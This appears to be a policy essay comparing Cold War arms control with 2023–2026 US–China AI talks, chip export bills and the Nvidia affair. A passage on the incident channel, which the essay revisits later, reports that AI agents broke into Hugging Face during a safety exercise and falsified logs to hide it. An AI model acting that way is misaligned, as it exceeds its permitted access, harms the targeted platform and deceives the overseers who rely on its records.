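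His second case is the peace between Egypt and Israel. Menachem Begin, an elected hawk, persuaded Israelis to give up the Sinai Peninsula, and 75 per cent of them supported the Camp David accords just before parliament voted. Anwar Sadat, an autocratic dove, went ahead even after several of his foreign ministers resigned. The two rivalries differed in geography, balance of power and whether they involved territory, which makes it less likely that one of those factors produced both results.

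But both cases had the same pairing of leaders and ended in peace, so they show that the pairing can work, but not how often it fails or how often other pairings succeed. Autocratic doves also face dangers outside elections. Islamist soldiers killed Sadat in 1981, and Soviet hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991, though mainly over the break-up of the Soviet Union. Both leaders had already made their agreements, but what happened to them might deter another autocrat from trying.

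The theory does help explain the timing of Reagan's success. He had been a hawk long before 1981, but his breakthrough with Moscow came only after Gorbachev took power. Goldfien suggests that a dovish leader in Moscow or Beijing could matter as much in today's rivalries as a hawkish one in the West.

### Senators and primary voters

The experiments measure what ordinary people think after reading a short description, but treaty votes depend on a hundred senators, who can hear classified testimony and question the negotiators. Senators therefore have less need to judge a treaty by the president's reputation. Unlike survey respondents, they can also ask the president for something in return for their votes, such as $85 billion in funding.

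The 2021 experiments included a separate analysis of respondents who resembled politicians in age, sex, education, income and interest in politics, to check whether elites would respond differently. Their answers were much the same as everyone else's. This suggests that people with these traits don't think differently from the rest of the public, but unlike politicians, none of these respondents had a party leader, a committee seat or a re-election campaign to consider.

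National opinion is also a poor guide to Senate votes. Polls in 1999 showed broad support for the test ban treaty, but the Senate rejected it. In December 2010 most Americans supported New START, but 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it, so a senator who opposed it had little to fear from the public. Even if surveys showed that Americans would accept a deal with China from a president they regarded as a hawk, 34 senators could still defeat it if it were a treaty.

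Primary voters are a smaller and more committed group than the public, and they hear from the deal's opponents for months. In the experiments, participants are told that the leader is a hawk, and no rival candidate argues that he has gone soft. Ford had supported the Vietnam War and larger defence budgets for years, but Reagan still nearly took the nomination from him in 1976.

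## American talks with China on AI and the reaction in Congress, 2023–2026

No president has sent the Senate a treaty with China on AI. Between 2023 and 2026, American and Chinese leaders issued a few short statements about AI and agreed to hold talks, none of which needed a vote in Congress. Members of Congress concentrated on export controls, which limit the sale of specified technology abroad, and especially on controls for the chips used to train and run AI systems. The Commerce Department had barred sales of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022. It can loosen or tighten such rules without asking Congress, but by early December 2026 legislators were close to restricting that power.

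### From Geneva to Busan

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards the White House said American officials had raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said Chinese officials had objected to American technology restrictions. The delegations issued no joint statement, and the governments announced no second round before Biden left office.

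Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments published summaries affirming that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it is clear that both accepted the principle. The United States conceded little, because it already had the same policy. The statement included no way to check compliance, and it covered the decision to use a weapon but not the AI systems that might supply warnings or suggest targets to the person deciding.

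Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time in Trump's second term, and mainly discussed trade. The Chinese summary listed AI among several fields in which the two countries could cooperate, but the leaders did not set up AI talks. In a bargain over export controls, Washington suspended for one year a rule extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms it had blacklisted, and Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need.

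### The incident channel

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to begin talks on AI safety. By mid-September the two sides had not held a session, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*. Trump had just dismissed the growing concern about AI's dangers as a "hoax". His team disagreed about whether to negotiate with China at all, and senior officials doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement.

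Xi then came to Washington for three days. On 26 September both governments said they would establish a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. It called the continuing talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing calls them an AI dialogue. "Superintelligence" usually means future systems that would outperform humans at everything, but the channel is for accidents that existing systems could cause.

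Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. An agent is a system that takes actions on its own. Such a break-in had already happened between American companies. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

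If agents like these broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the company would have to notice and report the incident to Washington quickly enough for a warning to China to be useful. Triolo therefore thought each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Noticing the incident may be the hardest step, since OpenAI did not know its agents had broken out in July until Hugging Face told it.

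The two governments would also have to decide whether the channel covers deliberate attacks or only accidents. Reporting an accident might reveal what a government's best systems can do, and asking about an attack might amount to accusing the other government of carrying it out. In September the leaders agreed to set up the channel without settling these details.

### Two American accounts of Shenzhen

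Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting that year. The next day, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology "may be too super". He gave no details, according to an NPR report, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump had long argued that regulating AI would help China win the race, so this was a real change in what he was willing to say. But the guardrails did not yet exist, and he did not say when the two countries would negotiate them.

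Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was more definite that day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. His words, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave the scope unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human involved.

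A rule covering any military decision could apply to a defensive gun that picks out and shoots down incoming drones faster than a person could react. A rule covering only the launch of a major operation would not cover that gun or most of the targeting software that armies use once an operation has begun. Even the narrowest version of the rule would go beyond the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons.

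Both accounts are American. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports Xi's opening remarks, but these were about the relationship in general, which he said had stayed broadly stable. Bessent's description is therefore weak evidence of what Xi thinks he accepted. Similarly, in 1974 Kissinger described Soviet assurances on emigration that Gromyko then denied giving.

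VOA had reported that the next round of the Super Intelligence Dialogue would probably take place around the Shenzhen summit, but neither KJZZ nor AsiaOne mentioned a round of the dialogue in its account of the trip.

### The measure that disappeared in 2025

While the leaders talked, Congress argued about chips, particularly Nvidia, the American company whose processors dominate AI. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Supporters tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress treats as must-pass.

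After the House and Senate each write a version of the NDAA, a small group of leaders and committee chairmen settles the differences. The administration lobbies for its last changes at this stage, and a provision can be dropped even if it has support in both parties, as the GAIN AI Act was. According to Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, Nvidia led the lobbying against the act with the White House's backing. Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

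In December 2025 Trump made another concession to Nvidia, allowing it to sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers if the American government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the company still could not sell to them.

### Three bills for 2027

Opponents of the sales tried again with stronger measures. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for what became the AI Overwatch Act, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill and endorsed a post claiming that "Never Trumpers" and former Democratic staff were orchestrating it. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the committee and sponsored the bill, replied that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but that he himself advised against it. In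 March the committee voted 42 to 0 for a version of the Chip Security Act.

| Bill | Leading sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Banks and Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) in the Senate; Mast in the House | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, let Congress block export licences, and limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres |
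| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton (Republican) in the Senate; Bill Huizenga (Republican) and Bill Foster (Democrat) in the House | Require a means of tracking advanced AI chips sent abroad, and require companies to report chips that end up with the wrong users |
| Match Act | Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch (Republicans), Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim (Democrats) in the Senate | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and apply American controls to their companies if they refuse |

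The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress only limited power to block licences. Under the version the committee approved in January, Congress could stop a licence by passing a joint resolution, but the president could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Mast modelled the bill on the rules for selling weapons abroad, under which Congress has had a similar power for decades but has never succeeded in stopping a sale with it. The Jackson–Vanik amendment was tougher because either house alone could end a waiver, but the Supreme Court ruled out such one-house vetoes in 1983.

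The ban on Blackwell-class sales would restrict a president more, because it would apply without a further vote. If it became law in December 2026 and lasted the minimum 18 months, it would end in June 2028, while Trump was still in office.

The Chip Security Act deals with chips that companies export legally to one country and buyers then move to China. Nvidia and other members of an industry group argued that tracking the chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. A larger set of companies told congressional leaders in September that even the impression of more government control over American chips would put off foreign buyers, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

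The Match Act concerns China's ability to make its own chips. The most important chipmaking equipment comes from ASML, a Dutch company, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese one, so rules that cover only American companies are not enough. Under the bill, American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and, if that failed, impose controls on the foreign companies. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026.

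In mid-July supporters arranged to add all three bills to the Senate's version of the NDAA for fiscal 2027. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, urged Washington to stop "weaponising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked a motion to open debate on the defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Schumer, the Democratic leader and a sponsor of the Match Act, held up his own measure because he objected to the war with Iran and the defence bill's overall cost. The NDAA then had to wait until after the midterm elections, though Senate Democrats used Xi's visit in September to demand votes on the chip measures.

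### The midterms and the Nvidia affair

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, is likely to become speaker when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. On 9 November he said he would work to keep the chip provisions in the final defence bill, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

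By then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted an extramarital affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. American intelligence had reportedly identified her as a Chinese spy. Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and American authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether it smuggled chips to China. Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded, and Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. Jensen Huang later told House committees in writing that he had never believed Alice Huang was a spy.

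Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Trump said that he and other officials had worked behind the scenes for Huang's return, which the news agency AFP considered a highly unusual intervention in a private company, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026).

On 1 December House members questioned Huang in private for nearly 12 hours. He acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had reached China but said the company had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. His admission helped supporters of the Chip Security Act, whose case depended on such diversion happening, but it did not establish that Nvidia had broken the law.

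The affair also drew attention to sales that the government had approved. The House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed in November that the administration had cleared the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including some companies on a Pentagon list of alleged military suppliers. The approved chips may not all have been delivered. Nvidia had said that its H200 licences attracted little interest, and H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

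On 2 December four members of Congress privately questioned Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of his testimony, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for the H200 sales early in 2026. Nvidia passed them to Chinese customers including Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits, and Teter explained the customers' views to American officials. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits. The testimony gave members of Congress who already distrusted the department evidence that Chinese buyers had commented on safeguards aimed at them, though a regulator can have good reasons to ask whether its conditions are workable.

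Republican leaders sounded different after the affair. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, saw a growing consensus for restrictions, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called new limits highly probable, according to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, a commentary in The Business Times. Nvidia softened its position. On 30 November it announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its chip-tracking software, and it signalled that it might accept limits on exports to American adversaries, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

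The three bills had strong support before the scandal and the election. Committees had approved two of them almost unanimously, and all three were in the Senate's defence bill by the summer. But the GAIN AI Act had also had bipartisan support, and Nvidia had defeated it in the closing negotiations. The scandal seems to have mattered most by weakening Nvidia at the same stage of the negotiations over the three bills. The election is a competing explanation, because Republican leaders knew that Democrats would control both chambers within weeks, and Republicans could gain by settling the terms first. The two events came within days of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

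### Bessent, Lutnick and Trump

The administration was divided over the same question. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favoured selling American chips to China, as Huang did, while Bessent took a harder line. Trump acknowledged both views.

Supporters of sales argue that China will build its own chips if it cannot buy American ones. Huang said that shutting Nvidia out would give Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, a protected home market in which to grow and improve. Trump made the same point on 20 November when he said of the Chinese, "they'll make them themselves." Opponents argue that China lacks advanced chips above all, and that each one it buys could help its AI companies catch up or strengthen its armed forces. Bessent noted that Chinese companies had placed few orders for H200s and thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, Beijing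 is already steering its companies toward domestic chips, and selling the H200 may do little to keep them dependent on Nvidia.

Bessent's side gained ground in November. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted shipments of advanced chips to South-East Asian countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. Eastland reports that the department acted at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, so Lutnick's department was carrying out a policy that Bessent's had pushed. Bessent played down the disagreement afterwards and said everyone was following Trump's instructions.

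After Lutnick withdrew from a planned Senate hearing on the chip approvals, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, threatened to subpoena him. About an hour later, on 1 December, the White House confirmed that Lutnick would testify, according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling': Tim Scott Threatens to Subpoena Lutnick*.

Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it none. He had repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, the central ban in the AI Overwatch Act, but had not endorsed any of the three bills. His staff were nonetheless helping to write them. Mast said the White House had added the provisions on overseas data centres to his bill, and officials gave technical advice on the Match Act. The White House may have concluded that the bills would pass and wanted to influence their wording.

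### The defence bill in December

Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three in the final defence bill, and people familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bills had changed very little.

ASML and other equipment makers won one concession. An earlier version of the Match Act would have stopped them from servicing restricted machines they had already sold in China, but the new version lets them do so with American permission. This could matter a great deal, because the machines need regular maintenance and a future administration could be generous or strict with permits.

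At that point the negotiators had not released the final text, though they expected to within days, and neither house had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures were much more likely to become law as part of it than on their own. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have to sign because he wanted higher defence spending and money for the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, was more cautious and put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent. Both spoke to Marketplace for *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) just before or as Scott gave his approval.

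West's reasoning is sound but not conclusive. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him. A second veto would be riskier for him now, during a war and with his opponents about to take over both houses. If he did veto the bill, supporters of the chip measures would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit of major economies, scheduled for 14 and 15 December at Trump's resort, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Their unfinished business was mostly about trade. The two countries had proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods, and their trade truce would expire on 10 January 2027. If the defence bill moved on schedule, Trump could be hosting Xi while the chip restrictions were before Congress or awaiting Trump's signature.

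## Presidents, parties and Congress: the Soviet and Chinese cases compared

Nothing Trump and Xi have agreed on AI needs the Senate's consent. Carter needed 67 votes for SALT II if every senator voted, and he spent much of 1979 bargaining for them. Many other differences between the two cases follow from this one.

### The missing veto

Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, but they cannot stop a president from holding a dialogue with Beijing, opening an incident channel or announcing a shared principle on his own authority. While the two countries are only talking, no senator has the leverage that Sam Nunn had when he asked Carter for more defence spending. Brendan Steinhauser, an AI safety campaigner, told Marketplace that he expected a bargain in which Trump gets Jensen Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers get more control over chips. But Trump would be making that concession for Huang,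 not for an agreement with China.

Opponents have slower tools, such as restricting funding. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with China without special clearance. A similar clause could keep American officials out of AI talks, though a president would probably answer that Congress cannot use the budget to control diplomacy.

Congress can also demand information. In August 2026 Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced four bills on export controls and espionage, partly to track China's AI capabilities through annual reports to Congress, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). Such reports would give critics official findings to quote against a president who said the talks were going well, though they would not stop a meeting. A stronger measure, modeled on the 2015 Iran law, would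 require the president to submit even a non-binding AI agreement to Congress for review.

Ordinary statutes could matter more, because they can take away what a president has to offer. Nixon promised Brezhnev lower tariffs that only Congress could grant. Trump has had more freedom because he can loosen chip controls himself. In Busan, he suspended one such rule in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths. If the chip bills become law, he will not be able to offer Blackwell-class chips in exchange for Chinese restraint on AI. According to a commentary in The Business Times, the aim is a law that future presidents could not bargain away either.

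The next president could also end the talks. Reagan ended American observance of SALT II with an announcement, and an AI dialogue is easier to abandon because it has no limits to observe. It can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Biden's officials met the Chinese once, in Geneva, and never held a second round. In September the White House said the Super Intelligence Dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but accounts of the Shenzhen summit mention no session.

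A treaty would again let a minority of senators block an agreement. Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats in November, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). If all 100 senators voted and all 54 Democrats were in favour, Trump would need 13 Republicans, as many as voted for New START in 2010, to reach the required 67 votes. Opponents could block the treaty with 34 of the other 46 senators. A joint resolution would need only six Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, but it would also have to pass the House.

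Those sums hold only if every Democrat votes yes, which is unlikely. Some distrust Beijing, and others would insist on verification that nobody yet knows how to provide. Democrats could also amend the treaty's text without any Republican help, and Beijing might reject their amendments. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure "a strong international agreement" with Xi, but one article is weak evidence that 13 Republican senators would vote for a treaty.

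### Two trade laws with different purposes

Congress is using trade law to limit a president's dealings with an adversary, much as Jackson did, but for nearly the opposite purpose.

| | Jackson–Vanik amendment | Chip bills, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Led by Democrats, under Republican presidents | Led by members of both parties, under a Republican president |
| Vehicle | A trade bill the White House wanted | The annual defence bill |
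| What it withholds | Normal tariffs and government credits | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| President's discretion | A waiver, if he has assurances on emigration | Export licences outside the ban, which Congress could vote to block |
| How the other side earns relief | By letting people emigrate | No route reported; the Blackwell ban lasts at least 18 months |
| Human rights | The central demand | Not a condition |

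Both groups of sponsors built wide support first and then attached their measure to a bill the president badly wanted. Sponsors of the chip limits began building support at least a year before the final negotiations. In November 2025 Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, offered a resolution against selling advanced AI chips to China, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). A year later, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) said a bill might pass with enough votes to override a veto. From January, an override would need 13 Republican senators and about 35 House Republicans if every Democrat voted for it.

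Unlike Jackson, who wanted a bargain with Moscow, the chip bills' sponsors mostly want to prevent one with Beijing. After Trump suspended export controls in his trade talks with Beijing, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, accused him of "selling off our tech advantage to China" in his office's *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*. Eastland describes a ban with a minimum length in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, and mentions nothing that China could do to shorten it. The conditions in the other two bills apply to allied governments and exporters, not to Beijing.

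This makes the bills easier for Beijing to accept in one respect. Soviet leaders objected to Jackson–Vanik largely because it interfered in their domestic affairs, whereas Xi does not have to change anything inside China or publicly refuse to do so. But the bills give him no reason to concede anything. The best evidence for Jackson's approach is that Brezhnev stopped collecting the exit tax in March 1973 in response to the amendment. An unconditional ban cannot produce a concession like that.

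The ban might also constrain Trump less than it seems. He told Fox News in November that he might let China buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A ban that began in December 2026 and ran for 18 months would end before then, though Congress could extend it.

Beijing has so far kept trade and AI talks apart. On 17 November China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with new American limits on chips for overseas data centres and threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump two days later. Similarly, Moscow rejected the trade agreement in January 1975 but went on negotiating SALT II. Neither case suggests that a trade restriction by itself ends security talks, although a president would find it harder to soften a statute than a rule like the chip limits.

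The two coalitions differ most on human rights. Jackson's broad coalition formed around identifiable people whom Moscow could release, while supporters of the chip bills talk about China's armed forces and the AI race. Senators still care about Chinese repression, but they raise it separately. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* reports that during Xi's September visit, ten senators from both parties asked Trump to press him to free detained pastors and members of religious minorities. They included Roger Wicker and Tim Scott, the committee chairmen who let chip measures into the defence bill. Those measures do not tie chip sales to the release of prisoners.

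Human rights also divided the Senate that week. Republicans blocked a resolution by Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, that condemned Chinese intimidation of critics abroad. In the 1970s a Republican president had trouble restraining his own party on Soviet repression, as the 1976 platform showed. In September 2026 most of the human rights pressure that Trump could not ignore came from Democrats.

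### Who attacks the talks, and from which side

In May, after Trump's visit to Beijing, Semafor found that senators did not divide neatly by party over AI talks. By September the party divide was clearer over Trump's wider dealings with Xi. Republicans defended Trump, and Democrats accused him of weakness.

| Senator | When | Position |
|---|---|---|
| James Lankford, Republican | May | For AI talks, which should set some international limits |
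| Andy Kim, Democrat | May | Open to AI talks, but wanted details |
| Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | May | Wary; thought talks would probably lead to theft of American technology |
| Steve Daines, Republican | September | Praised the summit and said the United States must keep its AI lead |
| Ron Wyden, Democrat | September | Said Trump was "giving away the store to China" |
| Chuck Schumer, Democrat | September | Said Trump was handing China the technology to win the AI race |
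| Elizabeth Warren, Democrat | September | Wanted an AI safety agreement, but with Congress setting chip policy |

Of these Democrats, only Blumenthal objected to AI talks themselves. Wyden attacked Trump's trade bargain, and Schumer attacked Trump's chip policy. An earlier report published by the Senate Banking Committee criticised the May summit on similar grounds, noting that the $17 billion a year in Chinese farm purchases announced by the White House was nearly 30 per cent less than in 2024.

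Many Democrats wanted Trump to go further on AI safety. Before Xi's visit, seventeen of them wrote to him to support the dialogue and ask for a formal agreement that included human control over autonomous systems and "technological verification" of its terms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, as IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who led the letter, and Warren, who signed it, had joined Wyden's protest over export controls.

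In 1972 the hawks who distrusted SALT I and the doves who wanted deeper cuts were mostly different senators. Today Warren and Van Hollen each combine a hard line on chips with a conciliatory one on safety. These positions are consistent if chip controls are a form of arms control, which is how Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, sees them. After Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, Kaine said that "arms control" usually brought nuclear weapons to mind but that threats now came "from a lot of places" (Blue Virginia). On this view, denying China chips and negotiating limits with it both control a dangerous technology. Beijing is unlikely to agree, since only China loses chips.

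Some research suggests that Trump's reputation may protect him. Mattes and Weeks (2018) asked 1,200 Americans about a fictional president who withdrew troops and cancelled exercises in the Arctic during a dispute with China. Compared with doing nothing, the gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove but only 12 for a hawk. Mattes and Weeks concluded that Trump might benefit from the same effect in his talks with North Korea that year, but Kreps, Saunders and Schultz were sceptical. Trump has at least two reputations, unlike the president in the experiment, who was clearly either a hawk or a dove.

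On AI regulation, Trump is the equivalent of a hawk. In September he called concern about AI's dangers a "hoax" and was reluctant to add guardrails, so when he promised joint guardrails in November, voters had more reason to think they were necessary than if a longtime supporter of regulation had promised them. On China he is less like Nixon or Reagan, whose hostility to communism was well established before they negotiated. Trump has imposed tariffs on China, but he has also approved chip sales and called Xi "my friend". When he was asked before Shenzhen about his officials' disagreements over how hard to press Beijing, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." People who think Trump likes deals for their own sake learn little about a deal's merits from his support for it.

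The hawk's advantage therefore partly carries over to the Chinese case. Republicans had not revolted against the dialogue by early December, but that may be due as much to Trump's hold over his party as to trust in his judgement. Republicans have been more willing to resist him on chips. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Banking Committee, predicted that several of the committee's Republicans would join Warren in pursuing Nvidia even if their party's interest faded under pressure from Trump.

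A Republican successor could face something like Ford's problem in 1976. Trump cannot run again in 2028, and a successor who continues his policy will not have his standing with primary voters. The ChinaFile essay on détente, written before any of these talks, listed a change of leadership in either capital as something that could disrupt a thaw in relations. A challenger would probably find chip sales easier to attack than an incident channel, much as Reagan found the Panama Canal easier to explain than missile throw-weight.

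Whether the Chinese case follows the Soviet one depends on what the talks produce. By 1976 Reagan could cite signed agreements, the Helsinki conference and a war in Angola in attacking détente, while the AI dialogue has produced little that anyone could accuse Trump's successor of giving away. If Congress writes the chip ban into law, a successor could cite it as proof of toughness. A Democrat would start with some protection from such attacks because the party's leaders have spent two years demanding tighter controls. But Carter was also more hawkish on defence by late 1979 than when he took office, and that did not save SALT II.

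### Spies, accidents and Taiwan

The Nvidia scandal tested how an outside shock would affect the AI dialogue. Bessent defended the dialogue on 10 November, while the scandal was breaking, telling a New York audience that the two governments expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that the spying allegations had not come up, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

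The scandal affected Congress instead. Owen Tedford, an analyst at the consultancy Beacon Research, saw a clear increase in momentum for the chip bills (quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*). The Soviet brigade in Cuba had a similar effect in 1979. Although the brigade had little to do with missiles, senators could respond by holding up SALT II, which was before the Senate. In 2026 there was no AI agreement to hold up, but the defence bill was awaiting final negotiations. A shock seems to do most damage to whatever Congress is about to vote on, which for now is trade with China rather than the dialogue.

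An AI accident could well speed up the talks. The 17 senators cited recent "safety incidents" as a reason to negotiate, and Washington and Beijing agreed on their alert channel about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The timing does not show that the break-in caused the agreement, especially as Trump was still dismissing the danger in mid-September. The break-in was also an American accident with an American victim. If Chinese software damaged an American hospital or power company, Americans would first ask whether Beijing had intended it. Bessent already speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, and an incident that looked deliberate would strengthen the position of senators like Blumenthal who think China is not a trustworthy partner.

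Taiwan is the most likely counterpart to Afghanistan. A ChinaFile essay cites analysts who think a costly confrontation there could create momentum for détente, as long as the two sides avoided war. The Cuban missile crisis is the usual precedent, though according to the essay it probably wasn't the main cause of the thaw that followed. An invasion or a blockade would instead make talks harder to justify. Carter could hardly ask senators to approve a treaty with Moscow in the same month that he was punishing it over Afghanistan, and a president facing a war over Taiwan would have the same difficulty explaining a meeting about AI.

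Beijing might also walk out first. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan, a much smaller provocation than a war. A spy scandal did not stop the AI talks, but a crisis over Taiwan probably would, at least for a while, much as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan halted the ratification of SALT II in 1980. Resuming the talks would be easier than reviving SALT II, since the president would need only Beijing's agreement and not the votes of 67 senators.

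## Companies, experts and the public: the Soviet and Chinese cases compared

In the 1970s American companies hoped for a large Soviet market but never got one. The Stevenson amendment limited new government credits for Moscow to $300 million over four years. Eastland reports that Nvidia alone made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, although it had told investors to expect no revenue there. American business clearly has far more at stake in China than it had in the Soviet Union, even though this compares sales with credits and a 1975 dollar bought several times what a dollar buys now.

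The two cases also differ in ownership. The Soviet state owned its missiles, and an American company that built ICBMs could sell them only to its own government. Private companies build the leading American AI models and the chips that run them, and Chinese companies want to buy the chips.

This affects what a president can promise. Nixon could freeze American missile launchers because the government owned them. To limit how companies train AI models, Trump would probably need a new law, which would give Congress a vote even on an agreement he had made alone. He already has some power over AI companies. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic, a leading American developer, to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdrew them from public use altogether (MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026).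 The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

### Chipmakers and AI developers

Other chipmakers besides Nvidia have a reason to protect sales to China. Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell have all earned more there than in the United States, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student's prize essay.

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in Townhall against the three chip bills. In 1998 he had voted for a defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts, and Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the rules. The Jackson–Vanik amendment supports his point about how long such laws last, as it applied to Russia for 21 years after the Soviet Union ended.

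Tiahrt also blames export controls for the rise of Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. This claim is less convincing, because Huawei would probably have grown without the controls. China had made self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing a national goal by 2020, two years before Washington barred sales of the most advanced chips.

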